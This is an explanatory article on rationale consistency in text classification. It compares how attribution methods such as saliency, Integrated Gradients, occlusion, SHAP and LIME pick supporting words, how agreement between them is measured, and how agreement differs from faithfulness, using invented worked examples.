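# Rationale consistency: whether different explainers and models pick out the same supporting words for a classification

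## What is a rationale, and which rationales are compared?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or social-media posts into misinformation and everything else. The best classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why they made a decision by reading their millions of internal weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that mark the words in a text that supported the classifier's decision, and these words form a rationale. Different methods often mark different words in the same text, and the marked words can also change with the classifier. Rationale consistency is the study of how much these rationales agree.

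A classifier assigns a probability to each class and chooses the class with the highest probability as the label. For example, a sentiment classifier might give the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative, and so label it positive. (All figures for this sentence are invented.) Someone who had to justify that label would probably underline "superb" and perhaps "acting".

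*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the supporting evidence by hand, describes rationales as "snippets that support outputs". *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) writes a human rationale as a row of zeros and ones, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). If a person underlines "acting" and "superb", the sixth and eighth of eight tokens, the rationale is 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1. An explainer is any method that produces a rationale for a given model and text. It usually gives each word an attribution score, a number for how much the word contributed to the predicted class. The rationale is then normally the k words with the largest scores, called the top-k words.

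Which words an explainer highlights can matter a good deal. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that removes a post as misinformation. The user appeals, and a content moderator has to work out what in the post led the model to remove it. Highlighted words would help, but suppose one explainer highlights a claim about a vaccine and another highlights the hashtags. The moderator then has two different reasons to give the user and no obvious way to choose between them.

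The moderator needs faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how well a rationale matches what people would mark or find convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be kept separate because an explanation can have either one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong.

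### How explainers score the words

A neural classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradient methods calculate how fast the class score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The simplest method, saliency, uses the size of this rate and ignores its sign. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) treats that size as the sensitivity of the decision to one dimension of the embedding. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the aim as finding which words "need to be changed the least to change the class score the most". Because saliency ignores the sign, "drags" and "superb" can both score high even though they move the class score in opposite directions.

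An embedding has many dimensions, so researchers have to combine the rates into one score per word, and how they do this can determine whether the method works well. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tried both the average of the values and the length of the vector (its L2 norm) in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. One explainer they tested, called input times gradient, multiplies each rate by the embedding value itself. For a Transformer network on sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset, input times gradient had a mean result over their five tests of explainers of 0.364 with the average and 0.796 with the length, on a scale from 0 to 1.

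Multiplying by the input makes sense in a linear model, where coefficient times value is exactly what a feature adds to the output. Neural networks flatten out, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its one input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ (for text it can be an embedding of all zeros) to the actual input x:

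$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output for the class, and the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). If the positive class gets 0.50 at the baseline and 0.92 for the full sentence, the scores of the eight words sum to 0.42. Integrated Gradients measures how much each word contributes to the difference in output between this text and a blank one, while saliency measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

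In occlusion, a blunter approach, the researcher deletes one word or replaces it with a blank, then runs the classifier again. The word's score is the resulting drop in the probability of positive. If the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.35 without "superb", that word scores 0.57. If it rises to 0.97 without "drags", that word scores −0.05. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with film-review sentences, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and found the negative scores useful for diagnosing errors. The most negative score from one of their networks, −0.90, went to "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label is negative. Removing the word raised the probability the network gave to that label. Sentences that concede one thing and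 assert another, as "The plot drags but the acting is superb" does, were among the patterns that misled the network.

Occlusion shows only what happens when a word leaves an otherwise complete text. In a review that contains both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either may change nothing, because the other still carries the label, and then both score near zero. Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, get round this by looking at every possible subset of the words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the score of word i as a weighted average:

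$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all the words, S is a subset that lacks word i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when "superb" is added.

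Eight words have only 256 subsets, so the full sum is easy to compute. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, which makes the full sum impractical, so practical versions sample a limited number of orders or take some other shortcut. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for a version of Shapley values and for a family of ways to approximate them. Neely and colleagues tested one SHAP variant that builds on Integrated Gradients and one that builds on DeepLIFT, a method that scores inputs by how much the network's activations differ from those on a reference input.

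LIME works with a stand-in. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the classifier, in the region around one text, by a model simple enough to read. The procedure goes like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
3. Give the copies closest to the original the most weight.
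4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which words are present, with a cap on how many words it may use.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores. The method therefore looks for the few words that best predict the classifier's behaviour on texts close to this one. Because the copies are random, the selected words can change from run to run. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this instability as well documented.

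Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME's rationale for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. No human annotator would have marked these words, so the rationale was implausible, but it was useful because it exposed a real defect in the data.

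Some networks already contain numbers that look like a rationale. Their attention mechanism takes a weighted sum over the positions in a text, and an attention-based explainer reads off the weights. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that these weights are generally poor guides to what drove a prediction, because the network has already blended each word with its surroundings before applying them. A large weight at "superb" may therefore partly reflect nearby words such as "acting" or "but". A transformer also has attention in every layer, so Neely and colleagues needed a further method, attention rollout, to get one score per token.

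One can also ask a language model that has labelled the sentence positive to name the words that supported the label. These words are its stated rationale. The answer is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation behind the label. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point about text generators that learn from human-written explanations: the training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

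The question "Which words mattered?" therefore has several meanings. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods including gradients, Shapley values and LIME. They sort the methods by choices that users rarely see: what the absence of a word means, which reference to measure against, and which altered inputs count as nearby. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. Two explainers can therefore differ over "drags" even when both calculations are correct.

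### Kinds of comparison

Explainer agreement is the overlap between the rationales that different explainers produce for the same classifier and text. Neely and colleagues studied it with five attribution methods and attention, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. Overlap can be measured in several ways, and they compared full rankings of the words rather than top-k sets.

Cross-model agreement is the overlap between rationales when the explainer and the text stay fixed and the classifier changes. The classifiers may have different designs, or they may share a design and differ only in the random numbers used to start training, as with the five copies of each network that Atanasova and colleagues trained. Rationales can differ without any error. One classifier might label the example sentence positive because of "superb", and another because the words after "but" usually decided the label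 in its training data. A faithful explainer ought to give these two classifiers different rationales. Ribeiro and colleagues used such differences to compare two newsgroup classifiers. Readers who saw LIME's rationales for both side by side could tell that the classifier with the higher accuracy was much the worse of the two.

Researchers also compare explainers' output with human markings and use the overlap as a measure of plausibility. Human annotators do not fully agree with one another either. DeYoung and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for checking factual claims. The annotators marked evidence for a label without knowing how any particular classifier works. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) concludes that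 rationales resembling human markings may not score well on the usual tests of faithfulness.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these comparisons, and "consistency" has several meanings. Atanasova and colleagues report that Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) used it for the difference between explanations of different models that make the same prediction. Atanasova and colleagues themselves define "rationale consistency" as the rank correlation between how much two models differ internally and how much their explanations differ, so an explainer does well if more similar models get more similar rationales. Neely and colleagues call the overlap between explainers "agreement", but note that others have used the word "consistent". Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for an axiom about a single explainer, which says that a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word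 contributes at least as much as before.

Two recent papers use "consistency" to describe reasons written in sentences. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "rationale consistency" as the share of human judges' reasons that also appear in the list of reasons given by a reward model, which is a model that rates other models' answers. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), "rationale-to-decision consistency" concerns whether a model's written rationale fits its own answer.

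From here on, "rationale consistency" means only agreement between explainers and agreement between models. The "rationale consistency score" is the correlation that Atanasova and colleagues introduced, and "plausibility" is a rationale's agreement with human markings.

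## How is agreement between two rationales measured?

Suppose two explainers, A and B, score each word of "The plot drags but the acting is superb" for the class "positive". The table shows invented scores and ranks the words by absolute score.

| Word | Score from A | Rank in A | Score from B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 7 | 0.01 | 8 |
| plot | −0.05 | 5 | −0.04 | 6 |
| drags | −0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 |
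| but | 0.10 | 4 | 0.35 | 2 |
| the | 0.00 | 8 | 0.02 | 7 |
| acting | 0.20 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| is | 0.02 | 6 | 0.05 | 5 |
| superb | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

Both explainers rank "superb" first. They differ over "drags", which counts against the label in A and slightly in its favour in B, and over how much "but" matters. The raw scores are hard to compare because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities on different scales. Researchers therefore mostly compare which words rank highest, in what order, and with what sign. The same formulas work for agreement between models if A and B stand for one explainer applied to two classifiers.

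### Comparing the top-k words

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined four measures on the top-k words, which they drew from interviews with data scientists. The basic one is feature agreement, also known as top-k overlap. If T_A and T_B are the two sets of top-k words, it is the share of the k places that the sets have in common:

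$$\text{FA} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

With k = 3, A's rationale is "superb", "drags", "acting" and B's is "superb", "but", "drags". They share two words, so feature agreement is 2/3. This measure ignores the order of the words within each rationale, the signs of the scores and all words outside the top k.

The other three add conditions. Write r(w) for a word's rank and s(w) for the sign of its score:

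$$\text{Rank agreement} = \frac{|\{w \in T_A \cap T_B : r_A(w) = r_B(w)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Sign agreement} = \frac{|\{w \in T_A \cap T_B : s_A(w) = s_B(w)\}|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement counts a word only if it has the same rank and sign in both lists. In the example, "superb" comes first in both with a positive score, while "drags" comes second in A and third in B, with opposite signs. Rank, sign and signed rank agreement are therefore all 1/3.

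Rank agreement still ignores signs, and it treats a word that is one place off the same as a word that is many places off. If a third explainer's list were "but", "superb", "drags", it would share two of A's three words, yet its rank agreement with A would be zero because the new word at the top moves the other two down a place. Sign agreement ignores order, and it makes sense only if both explainers produce signs. The two usual ways to get one score per word from an embedding are to take the average, which can be negative, or the L2 norm, which cannot, as the formulas in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) show. An explainer that uses the norm will be counted as disagreeing about the sign of every word that another explainer scores below zero, even though the norm doesn't indicate direction.

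All four measures can also depend on tiny differences in score. If B had given "acting" 0.11 instead of 0.08, "acting" would have replaced "drags" in third place. Feature agreement would have stayed at 2/3, but the other three measures would have risen from 1/3 to 2/3.

Jaccard overlap divides the shared words by all the words that appear in either set:

$$J = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

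The example has two shared words out of four, so J = 1/2. Like feature agreement, Jaccard overlap ignores order and sign. When both sets have k words, J equals FA/(2 − FA), so for any one text the two measures give the same information on different scales. Scores from papers that use different measures therefore can't be compared directly. For example, two sets of twenty words with ten in common have a feature agreement of 0.50 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

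### Comparing the whole ranking

Some measures do without a cut-off. Pairwise rank agreement, also from Krishna and colleagues, is the share of word pairs that both explainers put in the same order. Kendall's tau uses the same count but subtracts the pairs in opposite order. With C pairs in the same order, D in opposite order and n words without ties:

$$\text{Pairwise rank agreement} = \frac{C}{n(n-1)/2} \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

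Tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Eight words make 28 pairs. A and B order four of them differently: "drags" and "but", "acting" and "but", "plot" and "is", "The" and "the". They order the other 24 the same way, so tau is (24 − 4)/28 = 0.71.

Much of this agreement, which seems far better than a feature agreement of 2/3 or a sign agreement of 1/3, comes from an easy distinction. Both explainers rank "superb", "drags", "acting" and "but" above the other four words, which accounts for 16 of the 24 agreeing pairs. Among the top four words, tau is only 0.33. Tau also penalizes swapping "The" and "the", whose scores differ by 0.01, as much as swapping "drags" and "but". It ignores the size of the scores and, when the ranking is by magnitude, their signs.

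Spearman's correlation works with the difference d between a word's two ranks. Without ties it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation squares differences in rank, so one large move counts for more than several small ones. It has the same limitations as tau. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which compares rankings of training documents, rejects it because the bottom ranks can dominate the result. The same problem arises in a long review, which may have ten words that matter and several hundred others whose order is mostly noise.

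Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that uses the whole ranking but gives the top more weight. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use it to compare repeated runs of SHAP on tables of data such as credit applications. At each depth ℓ they compute A_ℓ, the overlap between the two top-ℓ sets, and then take a weighted sum over all n depths:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^{n}A_n, \qquad p = 1 - \tfrac{1}{n}$$

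"Superb" contributes to every term because it is in the top-ℓ set at every depth, while "the" enters only near the end. The example scores 0.89. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses a simpler related measure, average overlap, alongside Jaccard overlap and a version of Kendall's tau restricted to the top words. In the example, the overlaps at the first three depths are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, which average 0.72.

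The same pair of explanations scored between 0.33 and 0.89, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own data, where disagreement between explainers was slightly lower under less strict measures, such as a weighted rank agreement and a rank correlation over only the top-k words. A report that explainers "mostly agree" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

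### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two explainers that picked words at random would still overlap on average. If explainer A has a set of k words and explainer B draws k of the n words at random, each word in A's set has a probability of k/n of being in B's set. The expected number of shared words is k × k/n, and dividing by k gives an expected feature agreement of k/n. For three words out of eight, this is 0.375.

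To correct for this, subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible improvement on it:

$$\frac{\text{FA} - k/n}{1 - k/n} = \frac{0.667 - 0.375}{1 - 0.375} = 0.47$$

A value of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means identical sets. Researchers who study the stability of feature selection call this Kuncheva's index. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) writes it as (ot − k²)/(k(t − k)), where o is the number of shared features and t is the total number of features. Here that gives (16 − 9)/15, which is again 0.47.

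Chance correction accounts for the average overlap expected from random choices, but a single score can still be high by luck. B can choose three words from eight in 56 ways, and 16 of them share at least two words with A. A random explainer would therefore match or beat the observed 2/3 in 29% of cases, so one short sentence is very weak evidence that two explainers agree. Kendall's tau averages zero for random orderings, and two random orderings of eight words reach 0.71 less than 1% of the time. The observed tau is therefore harder to attribute to luck, though as shown above it may reflect only a shared distinction between weighty words and filler.

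Even a weak correlation becomes statistically significant when a text has enough words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) measured Kendall's tau between attention weights and other attribution scores, and cautioned that the fraction of texts with a significant correlation depends largely on input length.

The k/n baseline also wrongly assumes that explainers are equally likely to pick every word. If neither explainer ever chose "The", "the" or "is", both would draw from five words, the chance level would rise to 3/5, and the corrected overlap would fall from 0.47 to 0.17. Some studies therefore use baselines closer to their data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how different language models spread their attention over the same document. The agreement between a model and the consensus of the others was 0.87, but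 it was only 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document, so the models were not just sharing a pattern that would suit any text.

Hwang and colleagues use noisy copies of one ranking as their reference instead of fully random picks. They add varying amounts of noise to the ranking and measure the average distances between the copies. They use the smallest average as the threshold for calling two explanations different.

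### The choice of k

Feature agreement for the example depends heavily on where the cut-off falls:

| k | Shared words | Feature agreement | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.875 | −0.14 |

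At k = 7 the two sets share six of their seven words, which is the lowest overlap possible because each set leaves out only one word. For the same reason, a fixed k inflates agreement on short texts. Sentence pairs in the e-SNLI dataset range from 5 to 113 tokens. With k = 4, the overlap expected by chance is 0.80 on the shortest pair and 0.04 on the longest. A dataset of short texts can therefore appear to have more consistent rationales than a dataset of long ones, even when the explainers are no better matched.

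A larger k does not raise every measure. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features per person, Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as k grew, because exact matches in position become less likely further down the list. With n features, the rank agreement expected by chance is 1/n for any k.

Researchers have picked k in several ways. Krishna and colleagues used k = 11 for a corpus of news texts, which is about a quarter of the average text length. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five explainers by the Jaccard overlap of their top 20 tokens. In a preliminary check, cut-offs of 5 and 10 put too much weight on a few dominant terms and made the overlap vary more between pairs of explainers. Cut-offs of 50 and 100 added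 particles and other filler without changing the overall pattern much. That is a sensible reason for choosing 20, but results at all five cut-offs would be more informative. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of tabular and image data, reports overlap at the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features.

One could also use the scores to choose where to stop. In B's list, the score drops from 0.35 to 0.10 after the second word, so that is a natural cutoff. A cut between the third and fourth words, which score 0.10 and 0.08, would be close to arbitrary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) formalises a related idea as k-stability, which describes how far the top portion of one explainer's ranking can be trusted.

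### Other choices that change the result

Language models often split a word into pieces, and the explainer then scores each piece. Suppose a model splits "superb" in two, with A's 0.60 divided into 0.35 and 0.25 and B's 0.40 into 0.25 and 0.15. Both pieces now enter both top-3 sets. Feature agreement is still 2/3, but "superb" is the only whole word the sets share. It is safer to merge the pieces before ranking. *More Than Words* (2021) points out that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores can be added up, because both methods divide a total among the parts of the input. Saliency scores don't divide a total this way, so the researcher has to choose a rule for combining them. Adding them up would favour words that split into many pieces.

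Function words and punctuation are a harder case. If a researcher removes "The", "the", "is" and "but" from the example before ranking, A and B put the remaining four words in the same order, so their top-3 sets become identical. This improvement is misleading if "but" was real evidence, as it may well have been in a sentence that concedes one point to assert another. Punctuation is easier to dismiss. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that roughly 10% of the top-4 tokens from three gradient-based explainers were punctuation, on sentence pairs in which nearly every sentence ends in a full stop whatever the label. Removing punctuation does not always change agreement much. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, removing it raised agreement from 0.867 to 0.871 on one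 set of documents and lowered it from 0.840 to 0.836 on another set with a different weighting.

Researchers also have to decide whether to rank words by magnitude or by signed score. A's top three words by signed score are "superb", "acting" and "but", while B's are still "superb", "but" and "drags". Feature agreement is still 2/3, although the second shared word is now "but" instead of "drags", and tau over the whole sentence drops from 0.71 to 0.50. Signed ranking fits the idea of a rationale as the words that supported the label. Ranking by magnitude, as Krishna and colleagues and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues do, finds the words that mattered in either direction, so a label's "rationale" can include a word that counted against it.

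Finally, a study has to combine the scores from many texts into one number, and an average can hide how much those scores vary. A mean overlap of 0.67 could come from texts that all score 0.67, or from a set where the two rationales match exactly on half the texts and share one word in three on the rest. The difference matters to someone who needs an explanation of one decision. Hwang and colleagues therefore report the percentage of comparisons that exceed their disagreement threshold. The standard deviations that Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues give describe variation among their ten pairs of explainers, so they do not show whether agreement was steady from one medical abstract to the next.

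### A separate k for each text

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposes setting k separately for each text and explainer, an idea borrowed from event detection in time series. The method keeps a token if its score is higher than the scores of the tokens on either side and the mean score of the text. The number of tokens kept is k. Neighbouring tokens with high scores thus count as one signal, represented by the highest-scoring token.

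In the example, A's mean score is 0.07 and its peaks are "but", "acting" and "superb" (which, as the last word, has only one neighbour to exceed). B's mean is 0.12. "Acting" also scores higher than its neighbours in B, but its score of 0.08 is below the mean, so B keeps only "but" and "superb". The Jaccard overlap rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Neither rationale now includes "drags", the word on which the two explainers disagreed most sharply.

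Kamp and colleagues tested the method on e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had highlighted 4 tokens per pair on average, with a standard deviation of 3. They trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, ten times from different random seeds and kept the copy whose attribution scores differed least from those of the other nine, which had an F1 score of 0.89. They then compared six explainers: LIME, a version of SHAP, and two versions each of saliency and Integrated Gradients, with and without multiplying by the input.

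They also introduced their own measure, agreement@k. Each token's relevance is the share of explainers that include it in their rationale, and a text's score is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one explainer chose. For two explainers, the score is (1 + J)/2, so total disagreement gives 0.5 instead of 0. The top-3 sets in the example score 0.75.

With a fixed k, LIME and SHAP agreed most, especially when k was small. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or input times gradient was in the lowest group. Dynamic k mainly helped these two methods. For input times gradient, summed agreement with the other explainers was 0.10 higher than at a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than at k = 4, the human average. For Integrated Gradients, the gain over k = 4 was 0.01. Neither method gained anything over a fixed k above 5. Dynamic k therefore added little agreement, and its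 practical benefit was to provide a reasonable k when there are no human annotations to base one on.

Even those small gains were open to doubt, because longer rationales overlap more by chance, and dynamic k kept 7.3 tokens on average for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for SHAP. The same three researchers checked this in their 2024 paper by shuffling each explainer's scores within every text, applying dynamic k to the shuffled scores, and measuring how well the resulting rationale agreed with the original. Integrated Gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at 0.60 and with other explainers at 0.59 at most. Input times gradient also agreed less with some explainers than with its own shuffled scores.

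Kamp and colleagues then changed the threshold from the mean of all scores to the mean of the positive scores, which cut the average k for Integrated Gradients to 3.5. On the invented example, the stricter threshold removes "but" from A's rationale and leaves B's unchanged, so the Jaccard overlap falls from 2/3 to 1/3. On e-SNLI, every explainer now at least matched its baseline, though some barely did. Integrated Gradients' agreement with the other explainers was between 0.55 and 0.58, compared with 0.55 for its shuffled scores.

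The researchers had more success comparing phrases instead of tokens. If one explainer marks "are" and another marks "standing" in "are standing", they disagree on tokens but point to the same phrase. When the researchers counted a phrase as chosen if any of its tokens was, average agreement between pairs of explainers with the original dynamic k rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Random selections agreed at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so a little over a third of the rise could come from phrases being easier to match. However, the random selections imitated a fixed k of 4, and dynamic k with the original threshold usually marks more tokens than that, so the margins over random selection look somewhat larger than they are for both tokens and phrases. Phrases suit this task better than some others. In "not good", an explainer that marks "not" and one that marks "good" have picked the same phrase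 but given quite different reasons for a negative label.

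## How does agreement differ from faithfulness?

Agreement is how far two explanations highlight the same words, so it can be calculated from the two lists of words without the classifier. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model's behavior, so testing it requires changing the text and checking how the classifier's output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out rules for testing faithfulness. People should not judge it from the highlighted words, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. The test should not use the correct label, since wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. They also argue against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. A rationale approximates a longer calculation, so it always leaves something out, and a critic can find a counterexample to any explainer. They would rather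 measure how faithful an explainer is on a given task or kind of text, and judge whether that is enough for practical use.

### Tests that delete words

The usual tests come from DeYoung and colleagues. Write m(x) for the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class on the text x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the text without the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

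Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when a researcher removes the rationale, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is left, and a small fall is good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means the words were not sufficient.

For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness equals the occlusion score, so in "The plot drags but the acting is superb" comprehensiveness is 0.57 for "superb" and −0.05 for "drags". If the classifier's probability is 0.92 for the whole sentence and 0.88 for "superb" alone, the sufficiency of "superb" is 0.04. Sufficiency can also be negative.

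These formulas need a fixed set of words. For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-scoring words as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset. They also used a deletion curve, an idea from work on image classifiers that avoids relying on one cut-off. The researcher deletes words in order of score, highest first, and records the probability after each step. If the explainer put the important words at the top, the probability falls early. The average fall is

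$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x) - m(x\setminus r_k)\big]$$

where B is the set of cut-offs, r_k holds the words up to the k-th cut-off and r_0 is empty. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and averaged sufficiency in the same way.

The results depend on the classifier as well as the explainer, so they need a reference point. On film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, more than three times the 0.058 for randomly ordered words. Gradients scored 0.142 and attention 0.129.

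### Two words that do the same job

Suppose a classifier gives the text "superb acting, brilliant script" a 0.95 probability of being positive as long as "superb" or "brilliant" is present, and 0.50 if both are removed.

| Rationale | Probability with only the rationale | Sufficiency | Probability without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| brilliant | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
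| acting | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| all four words | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Agreement between explainers does not show whether their rationales are faithful. If one explainer selects "superb" and another selects "brilliant", their feature agreement is 0 because they share no word, yet each rationale passes a test of faithfulness with a perfect sufficiency of 0. If both select "acting", their agreement is 1, but "acting" has the worst possible scores on this text, with a sufficiency of 0.45 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

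Because occlusion misses redundant words, it scores all four words 0. Two occlusion programs that break ties alphabetically would therefore both put "acting" first. Shapley values would give "superb" and "brilliant" 0.225 each and the other two words 0.

"Superb" and "brilliant" together form the shortest rationale that does well on both tests. Highlighting the whole text does just as well, so the tests are informative only if there is a limit on the rationale's length. The deletion curve deals with this by giving a higher score when the fall comes early. If the researcher deletes "superb", "brilliant", "acting" and "script" in that order, the falls are 0, 0, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, including the starting point where nothing is deleted, and their average is 0.27. Deleting "acting" and "script" first gives an average of 0.09.

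Two explainers that choose identical rationales for the same model get identical scores, so they are equally faithful, though both scores may be low. Disagreement shows that at least one explainer missed the best rationale only when the test has a single best rationale of that length. For this text, comprehensiveness has a single best two-word rationale. Sufficiency has two best one-word rationales, "superb" and "brilliant", so a disagreement between them counts against neither explainer.

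Agreement between models needs even more care, because two models can make the same predictions while relying on different words. Suppose another classifier gives 0.95 only if "superb" is present. On any set of texts where "superb" and "brilliant" always occur together, its predictions match those of the either-word classifier, but a faithful explainer should still treat "brilliant" as irrelevant to the "superb"-only classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some existing tests assume the opposite, that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so an explainer that explains them differently is unfaithful. That assumption is risky when the predictions are compared on only one test set, and researchers have measured cases in trained classifiers where consistency and faithfulness diverge.

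### When faithfulness tests conflict

In the redundant-words example, "superb" gets the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests that delete words assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. But "superb" adds 0.45 when "brilliant" is missing and nothing when "brilliant" is present, so no single number describes its contribution.

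Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts can reverse a ranking. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, which measures how badly the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

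Here φ is the list of attribution scores, I is a random change to the input, and s is the model's score for the predicted class. In the proof, each change removes one feature, so infidelity is the average squared gap between a feature's attribution score and the drop in s when that feature is removed. Occlusion would get a perfect 0 on this version of infidelity, because its scores are exactly those drops.

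The model in the proof gives the full input 20 points. Removing one feature at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. Three explanations then score as follows:

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

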